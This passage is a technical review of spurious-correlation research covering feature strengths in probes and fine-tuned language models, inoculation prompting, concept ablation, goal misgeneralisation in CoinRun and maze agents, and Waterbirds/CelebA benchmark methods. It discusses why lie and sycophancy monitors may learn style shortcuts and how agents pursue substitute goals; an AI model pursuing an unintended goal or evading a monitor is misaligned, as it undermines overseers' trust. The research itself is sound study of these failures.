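Language and leetspeak were among the strongest features, and lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. So if the lies in a lie detector's training data always come with some feature of style, the detector will probably learn the style instead of the lying. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, these weak features did better under fine-tuning, especially harmfulness.

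For probes, a short calculation explains where the strengths come from. Suppose that Spanish shifts the average activations by a vector $u$ and English by $-u$, and that code shifts them by $v$ and prose by $-v$. The two training classes then have their centres at $u+v$ and $-(u+v)$, and a simple linear classifier scores a passage by its position along the line between them. Spanish prose sits at $u-v$, so its score is

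$$(u-v)\cdot(u+v) = |u|^2 - |v|^2.$$

If the score is positive, the probe groups Spanish prose with Spanish code. The probe therefore classifies by whichever feature moves the activations further, and a feature's strength is the square of that distance. This assumes that the shifts add up, as in the linearly factored features that Uselis and colleagues looked for in image models. Measured shifts in activation predicted the probes' strengths well but the fine-tuning strengths much less well, and the researcher couldn't establish why.

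A single rating also doesn't explain some fine-tuning results. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones classified by mood, but when the moods were swapped in training, it classified by confidence. Reversing the correlation changes nothing in the calculation for probes, and it rarely changed anything in the experiments. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label.

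### A third cell, or a sentence of instruction

The researcher then added one of the missing feature combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature. For Spanish and code, this could mean adding Spanish prose with the label Y. Only English code is then missing, just as waterbirds on land are missing from the reduced Waterbirds dataset. "Code" is now the only rule that fits the data, assuming that a single feature determines the label.

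Across the 663 pairs, the third cell moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats. This was enough for the classifier to get the fourth cell right in 69% of cases. The other 31% are failures of learning under the one-feature assumption. These failures became systematic once the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature, and most of them involved lying and the other safety-related features. Three cells are therefore least likely to be enough for the features that people would most like a monitor to detect.

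Naming the intended feature is an easier remedy. The researcher described the feature in the prompt and told the model to ignore every other property of the text. Fine-tuned models moved towards the named feature in a large majority of the contests, including most of those that feature had been losing. In the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even when the named feature was lying. The training passages and labels had not changed, so the instruction supplied the missing information. The model could use it because it had learned in pretraining what words such as "code" mean.

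The instruction naming the feature came before the passage, so it could have influenced the passage's activations, but those activations and the probes' outputs barely changed. Naming a feature seems to change how the model answers but not how it represents the text.

AI tools wrote and ran most of the experiments for this work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall story was correct at around 80%. The researcher's main worry was the pipeline that generated the passages.

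### Sentence patterns as a spurious feature

Language and leetspeak are easy to see. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a less visible feature, the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on facts from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, and no other type of fact used that pattern. At test time they asked for the same facts in patterns borrowed from other types:

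| Model size | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% |

Replacing words in the usual pattern with their antonyms reversed the meaning of the sentence, but accuracy stayed at 90% or more. The models had evidently learned to rely on the pattern, and the largest model did no better than the smallest.

This may not have been a mistake. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording neutral, so a prompt about a person doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a birthplace or an occupation. If the training data include both kinds of question, the pattern is the best available clue. A model that answers with an occupation when given the pattern for occupations is then using the information it has, but the test counts its answer as wrong.

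Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models. When they reworded prompts for judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85% for familiar patterns and 48% for unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they couldn't confirm that it had trained on the data in question. They also had no record of which patterns each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it. But a prompt that worked will usually do better after rewording than one that failed, even without a spurious correlation.

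*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) avoids this problem by varying the strength of a correlation directly. It reports that stronger correlations made models worse at recalling facts about people in their training data, and less likely to refuse questions about people who weren't. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help.

### Naming the unwanted behaviour

One way to discourage a model from learning an unwanted feature is to name that feature in the training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model also answered other kinds of question in Spanish and in capitals. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out at test time, the model answered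 in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

The inoculated data don't determine this outcome. Every answer in them comes with the instruction, so a model that always speaks Spanish would fit them just as well. But a model that follows instructions already gives Spanish a high probability when told to speak it, so the Spanish in the answers causes little loss and little change to the weights. The capitals still have a low probability, so learning them lowers the loss.

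Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first teaching a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to a planted spurious correlation. They filtered restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. They then trained Llama 3 8B to predict the ratings and tested it on reviews with the correlation reversed. Ambiance alone can't distinguish a 3 from a 4, so under the one-feature assumption the training data rule out ambiance as the explanation for the ratings, and relying on it is a failure of learning.

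During training, Wichers and colleagues told the model that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher ratings. The best version of this instruction restored most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Instructions about an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, did much worse. Before training, researchers can estimate how well an instruction will work by measuring how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour in the original model. For the restaurant reviews, these two measures had a correlation of 0.90.

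Small changes in wording can make the method much less effective. In a task designed to teach sycophancy, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but it worked much less well when "Behave" was replaced with "Respond". The developer also has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance and find words that elicit it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often failed to elicit harmful behaviour before training, perhaps because the models refused, and that asking for a villainous adviser worked better.

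Also, some prompts can still bring out the unwanted behaviour after inoculation. When told to rely on ambiance, the model from Wichers and colleagues did so more than an ordinary model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used an invented word as the cue in training, reports that prompts negating the cue often still brought the behaviour back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt is more likely to do this if it puts the model into an internal state similar to the one it had in training, and similarity of wording is a poorer predictor.

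A few examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one can supply some of what inoculated data lack. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes training sets in which 5% of the examples were of this kind. When those examples had a neutral prompt and only the rest had the inoculation prompt, models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one, on average over six tasks. In one task, they showed more of the unwanted trait.

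### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues mention an alternative that works on activations instead of prompts, the concept ablation fine-tuning of Casademunt and colleagues. Suppose a unit vector $u$ in the model's activations represents "this text is in Spanish". During fine-tuning, one replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h - (h \cdot u)\,u,$$

which sets the component along $u$ to zero. On the grid of Spanish code and English prose, a classifier can then no longer lower the loss through that direction, and "code" becomes the easier rule. If other directions also carry information about the language, training may still find them.

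A person has to decide which concept is unwanted, as with an inoculation prompt. Preventative steering, a related method, pushes activations towards the unwanted trait during training, so that training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it.

Deleting a concept can also remove something the task needs. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore aims to remove the correlation but keep the underlying factors, and reports better results than earlier methods on real fine-tuning tasks. Its method is meant to find the correlations without supervision, but if the training data contained only Spanish code and English prose, it would need information besides the labels, such as what the model learned in pretraining.

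### CoinRun

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. The classic example of such an agent learning the wrong rule comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), who trained an agent on the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in all 100,000 training levels it lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

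When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the intended one.

With the coin always at the end, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so this is another failure of information. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents on levels where the coin was sometimes elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels (2,000 counterexamples in 100,000 levels) greatly reduced the failures, and higher shares reduced them further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier report on the experiment, includes the same comparison, and a commenter estimated from its graph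 that failures fell to a third when 2% of the levels had random placement.

Other games gave similar results:

- **Cheese in a maze.** In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When it was somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. The agents continued to use location as a guide until the region was quite large, although many training mazes now contradicted "go to the corner".
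- **Colour or shape.** An agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had never separated colour from shape, so neither choice is wrong by the evidence the agent had.
- **Keys and chests.** The reward came from opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so it paid to collect every key. With twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

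### Why the skill survived and the goal did not

Enemies and obstacles were in different places in each of the 100,000 training levels, so an agent could not earn the reward by memorising a sequence of moves and had to learn a general ability to avoid them. The coin was always in the same position, so the training levels did not determine whether the agent would learn to go to the coin or to that position.

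Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn a substitute goal, such as "go right", when it is easier to learn than the intended one, either because it relies on simpler features, in line with simplicity bias, or because it gives more frequent feedback. Moving right is a very simple policy, since the agent doesn't need to recognise anything. Keys give more frequent feedback than chests.

"Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and no single component of the network needs to represent that goal. The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases. So the actor had learned to go right, even though the critic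 had learned to predict high reward near the wall.

To distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One averages over possible goals $R$, the other over fixed rules $d$ that map what the agent sees to an action:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

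Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or rule. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. The researchers tested this definition on paths they generated by hand in a small grid world. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 under $p_{\text{agt}}$ and 30 under $p_{\text{dev}}$, where lower means more probable. Mostly random paths had values of 72 and 69, so the definition correctly classed them as showing a lack of skill. The researchers note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

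### Seeking out the levels where the goals differ

If a few training levels separate the intended goal from the substitute, one can train on those levels more often. The difficulty is finding them without knowing the substitute in advance. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose choosing levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and what the agent achieves there:

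$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\theta$ the level and $V$ the expected return. Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze, and the cheese is there in 99% of the levels. If the mouse scores 1 in those levels and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.99, which is 0.01 below perfect. Ordinary training maximises the average, so it may not improve the policy further. But an adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret will show the mouse only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is 1.

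Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both parts of this argument. If returns lie between 0 and 1, training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return can produce a policy that pursues the substitute goal whenever the separating levels make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the training levels. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of levels. The second result requires a reliable reward in the separating levels and an adversary that can reach them.

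In experiments with three maze games, agents trained the ordinary way pursued the wrong goal until separating levels made up about 10% of the training data in two games and 1% in the third. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. All the regret-based methods worked in the cheese-in-the-corner game when separating levels made up 1% of the data. The most advanced method, which also edits levels to create similar new ones, succeeded in every game down to the smallest nonzero share tested, 0.001%, but it needed the exact best return for each level, which a program computed by solving the maze. When it had to estimate that return from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game.

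These results separate the two kinds of failure. When 0.001% of the levels have the cheese away from the corner, the data already contradict the substitute goal, and a better method can use those levels. When there were no such levels, the regret-based methods failed too, unless the editing could move the cheese away from the corner and so create them.

### One bit of human feedback

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to fix the original failure in *CoinRun* without using any reward from levels where the coin had moved. Their method, ACE, uses unlabelled images from 50 such levels to produce two candidate reward functions that both fit the training levels, in effect "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". A person then looks at one picture for each candidate and chooses between them.

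| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent barely beat a rule that ignores the coin. The person's choice between two pictures supplied the one bit of information that the training levels lacked. Pursuing both goals without asking the person also helped. An agent can often do this because the coin may lie on the way to the end of the level, whereas a classifier has to give the cow on sand one label. ACE is a company's proprietary algorithm, so other researchers can't easily check how it found the two candidate goals. A task with many possible goals would also require more than one bit.

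### Predicting an agent's preferences

Feature ratings can also predict agents' choices. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many of the agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. Afterwards, each agent faced pairs of objects, most of them new to it. Elo scores fitted to some of its choices predicted which object it would prefer in 89.73% of the other pairs, although nothing in training had required these preferences to be consistent.

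These agents relied more on shape than colour, whereas the agent from Langosco and colleagues relied more on colour. Both teams used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm, so it would be unsafe to conclude that networks generally rely more on shape.

Brown and Young explain the effect of training history with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises those values until the object reaches a fixed target. Suppose that the target is 2, all values start at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. If the second stage uses a red ring, that object already has a value of 1, so training adds only 0.5 to "red" and 0.5 to "ring":

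| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After the red cross** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **After the red ring** | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent now prefers a black cross to a black ring, although it was most recently trained on a ring. The shared feature, red, has kept the ring shape from gaining much value. Brown and Young observed these effects in their agents. Early goals persisted, and a feature common to both stages grew stronger and limited how much value the new feature gained. Their full model also accounts for features that are easier to learn or that the network confuses with each other. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, the order of the stages explained only a small part of the differences between agents, and they trained each agent only once.

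### Models trained on far more varied data

A large language model has been trained on plenty of Spanish prose and English code before fine-tuning. These combinations are missing only from the fine-tuning data, so the model can already represent them but lacks the link between the label and one of the features. A one-sentence instruction can be enough to supply that link. The CoinRun agent started from random weights and had played only one game, so it had learned nothing about coins beforehand that an instruction could draw on.

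These experiments can show which features models tend to use when the data fit more than one, and some of these tendencies hold across models. The ranking of features by probe strength was nearly the same in four other language models of up to 32 billion parameters, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92. The proof about average returns doesn't depend on model size or task. If situations that distinguish two goals are rare enough, a high average score is no evidence of which goal an agent has learned, however varied its training was otherwise.

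The ratings are harder to apply to natural data, where many features vary together. When the researcher correlated six features with the label instead of two, the probe results agreed less well with the fine-tuning results. The experiments also set the share of counterexamples in advance, from none to a few percent. In a large training set, that share differs for every pair of features, and measuring it requires knowing which two features to compare.

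## Benchmark comparisons of training methods

Most published methods against spurious correlations rely on a person to name the spurious feature in advance. For Waterbirds, that person labels pictures with their background as well as their bird. The methods mostly target rare combinations of features, and they differ in how they make rare examples count for more and in how many background labels they need.

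### Making rare examples count for more

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, multiplies it by $e^{\eta L_g}$ after every training step, where $L_g$ is the group's loss, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. With $\eta = 0.01$, the weight of a group with a loss of 2 grows by a factor of about 6.7 over 100 steps relative to that of a group with a loss of 0.1. The method needs the background label of every training picture. It also needs strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the network can fit the training data, because a network that has memorised every picture has almost no loss in any group, which leaves no worst group to prioritise.

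Just Train Twice, from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), needs no group labels in the training set. It trains one network with ERM, then gives extra weight to the training pictures that network gets wrong when training a second network. These errors are meant to be mostly birds on unusual backgrounds. The first network has to stop training early, since by the end it might get every training picture right. A picture can also have a high loss because the bird itself is hard to make out, another weakness that Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decompose-and-Compose*.

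Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrain only the last layer of an ERM network, using data with equal numbers from each group. When Noohdani and colleagues did this to their own Waterbirds network, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 92.3%. The earlier layers must already have represented the bird well, so most of the error came from how the last layer used that information.

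Logit adjustment changes the network's outputs during training (logits are the outputs before their conversion into probabilities). Suppose a second model, $b$, gives the probability of each label from the background alone. The main network $f$ then trains on the loss

$$\ell\big(y,\; f(x) + \log b(x)\big),$$

and at test time one drops the term $\log b(x)$. If $b$ gives "waterbird" a probability of 95% on water and 5% on land, a waterbird on water has a loss of only 0.05 before $f$ contributes anything, and a waterbird on land has a loss of 3.0. The main network therefore has little to gain from the background and much to gain from the bird. One can obtain $b$ by counting groups or, as in a version called logit correction, by training a network that is meant to pick up the spurious feature.

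The table gives worst-group accuracies on standard Waterbirds. Noohdani and colleagues compiled most of them, partly from the original papers. The logit correction figure is from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026).

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 70.8% |
| Just Train Twice | validation data | 86.7% |
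| Logit correction | validation data | 90.5% |
| Group DRO | training and validation data | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation data, also used for retraining | 92.3% |

Fazla and Hashemi report 91.9% without any group labels. They first train a network that gives extra weight to the easiest examples, so that it learns mostly the background. A second network, trained with logit correction, learns mostly the bird. They use the losses of the two networks to identify which pictures have an unhelpful background and which have a difficult bird, then select a tenth of the data and train an ordinary ERM model on it. The method replaces labels with the assumption that whatever a network learns first is spurious.

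All of these methods need examples that contradict the shortcut. If the data contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, the first network in Just Train Twice makes no informative errors, and there is no way to build a balanced set for retraining the last layer.

### Deleting one group at a time

Mahajan and colleagues tested how training methods perform when a combination of features is missing from the training data rather than rare. They deleted one group from the training and validation data of existing benchmarks and left the test data unchanged. They repeated this for every group and averaged the worst-group accuracies. For each method, they fine-tuned the same pretrained network with five random settings and kept the setting that performed best on the groups still present in the validation data.

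Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, the benchmarks included MultiNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The spurious feature there is the presence of negation words, which are more common in contradictions. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first on the standard benchmark and then with a group deleted:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | NICO++ |
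|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.3 → 43.0 | 52.0 → 39.0 | 68.0 → 7.5 | 35.3 → 35.3 |
| Group DRO | 87.3 → 42.3 | 91.0 → 67.8 | 57.0 → 34.3 | 33.7 → 36.7 |
| Logit correction | 88.7 → 75.5 | 90.0 → 57.4 | 74.3 → 54.3 | 35.3 → 35.3 |
| IRM | 72.3 → 28.7 | 67.7 → 40.1 | 54.3 → 8.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| CRM | 86.0 → 78.7 | 89.0 → 81.8 | 74.7 → 58.7 | 39.0 → 40.3 |

The NICO++ training data already lack 23 of 360 combinations, so Mahajan and colleagues only had to delete those combinations from the validation data. Both NICO++ figures therefore describe training with missing combinations.

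On Waterbirds, group DRO went from 25 points above ERM to slightly below it. Three of the four Waterbirds groups and five of the six MultiNLI groups pass the graph test, so under the additive assumption these are failures of learning. CRM, which builds in additive energies, lost only about 7 points on Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Why weights cannot reach an empty group

A deleted group has no examples to weight, so group DRO can affect performance on it only through the other groups. If waterbirds on land are missing, every land picture in training shows a landbird, whatever the weights. The weights can only change how well water predicts "waterbird", by counting the 184 landbirds on water more or less heavily.

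That indirect help can still be worth having, as the results for each deleted group show:

| Group deleted from Waterbirds | Training pictures left | ERM | Group DRO | Logit correction | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 1,297 | 67.0% | 59.7% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 4,611 | 28.0% | 11.7% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 4,739 | 38.3% | 67.0% | 79.0% | 83.7% |
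| Waterbirds on water | 3,738 | 38.7% | 31.0% | 69.0% | 75.0% |

Group DRO did much better than ERM when waterbirds on land were missing from the training data, but worse when landbirds on water were missing. In the second case, weighting the three remaining groups equally would raise waterbirds' share of the total weight from 24% to two thirds. This would favor "waterbird" as the guess for an unclear picture, which is wrong for the missing group.

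Two of these deletions also leave very few birds of one kind. Removing the waterbirds on water leaves only 56 waterbirds in the training set. IRM then had a worst-group accuracy of 0.3% and an average accuracy over the four groups of 51.3%, about what one gets by always answering "landbird". Such a result is weak evidence about combining features.

Group DRO's average on MultiNLI combines very different results for two kinds of deleted group. When the deleted group contained negation words, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was between 57.3% and 74.0%, compared with 14.0% to 20.0% for ERM. When the deleted group contained none, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy never exceeded 1.7%. Most sentence pairs have no negation words, so deleting a group without them leaves one of the three labels with only a small, atypical set of examples. Group DRO can give those examples more weight, but the network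 still has no typical examples of that label to learn from.

Logit correction lost much less on Waterbirds, and its formula suggests a reason. If waterbirds on land are missing, the background alone determines the label of every land picture. The term $\log b(x)$ then brings the loss on these pictures close to zero, so they barely influence the main network. The network has to learn from the water pictures, which all have the same kind of background, so the bird is the only useful difference between them. The scores fit this account. Logit correction reached 79% to 82% when the shared background had 184 examples of the scarcer bird, and 69% to 72% when it had 56.

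The account doesn't explain the CelebA results. Removing blond women from the training set leaves 1,387 men as the only blond people. By the same reasoning, the network should learn to recognize blond hair from pictures of these men, but logit correction had a worst-group accuracy of only 21.0%, compared with 73.3% for CRM and 4.0% for ERM. Perhaps what the network learned about blond hair on men didn't apply well to women.

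### What CRM's advantage depends on

CRM's lead is largest on CelebA, where it scored 14 points higher than the next best method. Its lead on Waterbirds is too small to be strong evidence that it is better. CRM scored 78.7% there and a version of logit adjustment that uses group labels scored 77.3%, with standard errors of more than a point for each. CRM also isn't the best method for every removed group. When Mahajan and colleagues removed the men without blond hair from CelebA, ERM scored 86.7% and CRM scored 85.0%.

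Omitting the step that recalculates the bias terms lowered CRM's worst-group accuracy on every benchmark. On the five benchmarks other than Waterbirds, the drop was between 9 and 28 points. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA and from 58.7% to 30.4% on MultiNLI.

CRM also assumes that all combinations are equally common at test time, which is false for most of the test sets. When Mahajan and colleagues gave CRM the true shares for CelebA, its average accuracy rose from 91.1% to 94.3%, but its worst-group accuracy fell to 34.1%. Blond men are rare in the test set too, so a classifier that uses the true shares should require more evidence before labeling a man blond, and it therefore misses more blond men. Because the group is small, these misses lower worst-group accuracy much more than average accuracy. A developer who mainly cares about the total number of errors might reasonably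 prefer this version despite its lower worst-group accuracy.

The gap widened with more spurious features. Mahajan and colleagues added glasses, hats and earrings to the CelebA labels, making 32 groups. With one group deleted, CRM's worst-group accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 34.3% for logit correction, the next best method. CRM has one energy for each feature, whereas the other methods treated the four spurious features as a single feature with 16 values. Some of the groups are probably very small. On the full data, logit correction's average had a standard error of 26 points over three runs.

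In simulations where the additive energy assumption holds exactly, CRM needed more combinations than the theory requires. It reached about 90% accuracy when trained on a fifth of all combinations of two features. With 50 values per feature, that is 500 combinations, although 99 well-chosen ones would determine the rest.

### Filling the gap with edited or generated pictures

Noohdani and colleagues try to create images with the missing feature combinations by recombining parts of existing images. Their method, Decompose-and-Compose, first finds the region of each image that most influences a trained ERM network's output. It does this by masking the least influential pixels in steps of 20% and stopping where the loss starts to rise steeply. It then pastes the influential region of one image onto the rest of an image with a different label, and retrains the network's last layer on the combined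 images. The method reached 92.3% worst-group accuracy on standard Waterbirds.

The influential region might be the bird or the background, and the training labels don't determine which. Noohdani and colleagues therefore try both assumptions and keep the one with the better worst-group accuracy on validation data. The region was mostly the bird in Waterbirds and mostly the digit in Dominoes, a dataset that joins a handwritten digit to a photograph whose content is the correct label. This choice is one bit of information, like the human choice between two pictures in the CoinRun experiment. The validation data can provide it only if they contain the unusual combinations. If every validation picture showed a cow on grass or a camel on sand, models trained under either assumption could reach 100% accuracy.

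Cutting and pasting works less well when the features don't occupy separate regions. On CelebA, Decompose-and-Compose scored 81.9%, compared with 88.3% for last-layer retraining. Noohdani and colleagues note that the hair itself contains a spurious cue, its volume, which is correlated with the hair-colour label.

Image generators can supply backgrounds that the dataset lacks. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses one pretrained model to find the labelled object and another to trace its outline. A generator then paints four new backgrounds around the object from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". Before learning any labels, the network learns to represent the same object similarly on different backgrounds. Group DRO is then used to train the classifier. The method reached 92.5% on standard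 Waterbirds, and 89.6% without the step that matches representations across backgrounds.

That is about the same as last-layer retraining achieves with a much simpler method, but Yadav and colleagues didn't delete any groups. Their method might have an advantage when groups are missing, because it can put a waterbird in a forest even if no training image shows one there. The developer tells the first model which object to look for, and this also specifies which feature is core. In principle, that is enough to resolve even the ambiguity in the grid of cows and camels.

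Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, did test a missing combination. They trained a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, on CelebA without any blond women. A diffusion model learns gradients of the log density, and their method, CoInD, adds a penalty that pushes these gradients towards

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c_1, c_2) - \nabla_x \log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{2} \big[\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c_i) - \nabla_x \log p(x)\big].$$

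Here $c_1$ is hair colour and $c_2$ is sex. This is the additive energy assumption again, written in terms of gradients.

Without the penalty, the model sometimes generated beards when asked for blond women. The ordinary diffusion model scored 41.3 for how well its pictures matched the requested features, CoInD scored 85.4, and an ordinary model that had seen all four combinations scored 96.6. Gaudi and colleagues then generated 20,000 pictures, spread evenly over the combinations, and trained a classifier for blond hair on them. Its worst-group accuracy was 80.7% with CoInD's pictures and 55.8% with the ordinary diffusion model's.

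The comparison between the two generators is the clearest evidence, because everything else was the same. CoInD also beat CRM's 73.3% for this deletion, but Gaudi and colleagues took that figure from Mahajan and colleagues, who used a different network. CoInD's overall accuracy was 84.1%, compared with CRM's 93.0%. A generator that satisfies the assumption more closely may produce less realistic images, which would make a classifier trained on them less accurate.

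### Why studies of IRM disagree

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared methods for learning from several environments on a common set of benchmarks called DomainBed. When all the methods were carefully tuned, invariant risk minimization (IRM) had no consistent advantage over empirical risk minimization (ERM). Results were similar in WILDS, a second large comparison, for naturally occurring shifts. Yet IRM beat ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 points in the nine text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues.

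The studies used different kinds of environment. In one DomainBed dataset, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These look very different, but a shortcut may be equally reliable in all of them, in which case IRM does not penalize a model for using it. Grunenwald and colleagues built their environments so that the shortcut's reliability varied. For example, they inserted the word "moon" or "sun" throughout book reviews to signal whether readers had found the review helpful. The signal matched the label for 70% of reviews in one environment and 90% in the other.

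An earlier experiment by Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) supports this explanation, because it varied the environments within one task. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

Other choices in the 2026 study also favoured IRM. At test time, the inserted word always indicated the wrong label, so a model that relied only on this word would score zero. If the word matched the label in 80% of the ordinary validation reviews, the average of the two environments, the reported accuracies imply that ERM was right for about 99% of reviews with a matching word and 12% of the others. IRM would have been right for about 78% and 67%. By these estimates, IRM's advantage would have been about 17 points instead of 55.5 if the word had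 carried no information at test time.

Wrong training labels also made ERM rely more on the shortcut. In the experiments with inserted words, Grunenwald and colleagues flipped a fifth of the training labels, which limits how well the text itself can predict them. In separate runs with correct labels, ERM scored 80.7% on news articles with the correlation reversed, and IRM scored 73.3% at the penalty strength used in the main experiments. With a quarter of the labels wrong, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM scored 80.5%.

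The language model's weights were frozen, so training adjusted only a linear classifier with 768 inputs. A large network whose weights are all trained can memorise its training examples, which undermines the IRM penalty. An example with a margin of 10 contributes only about 0.0005 to the gradient that IRM penalises, whether the network used the shortcut or memorised the exceptions. Once every example has a margin this large, the penalty is close to zero in every environment. Mahajan and colleagues trained all the weights, and even with all groups present, IRM beat ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA but did worse on MultiNLI.

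Despite its gains, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM on ordinary validation data, where the shortcut still worked.

The study's results are inconsistent for shortcuts produced by a hidden common cause. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty strength for IRM by comparing four strengths on each dataset, with different shares of wrong labels. In that comparison, ERM beat all four versions of IRM in all 12 cases with a hidden common cause. The text nevertheless describes every version of IRM as consistently better, and in the main results IRM leads by 6.9 to 45.5 points for this mechanism. The two sets of results agree much better for the other two mechanisms.

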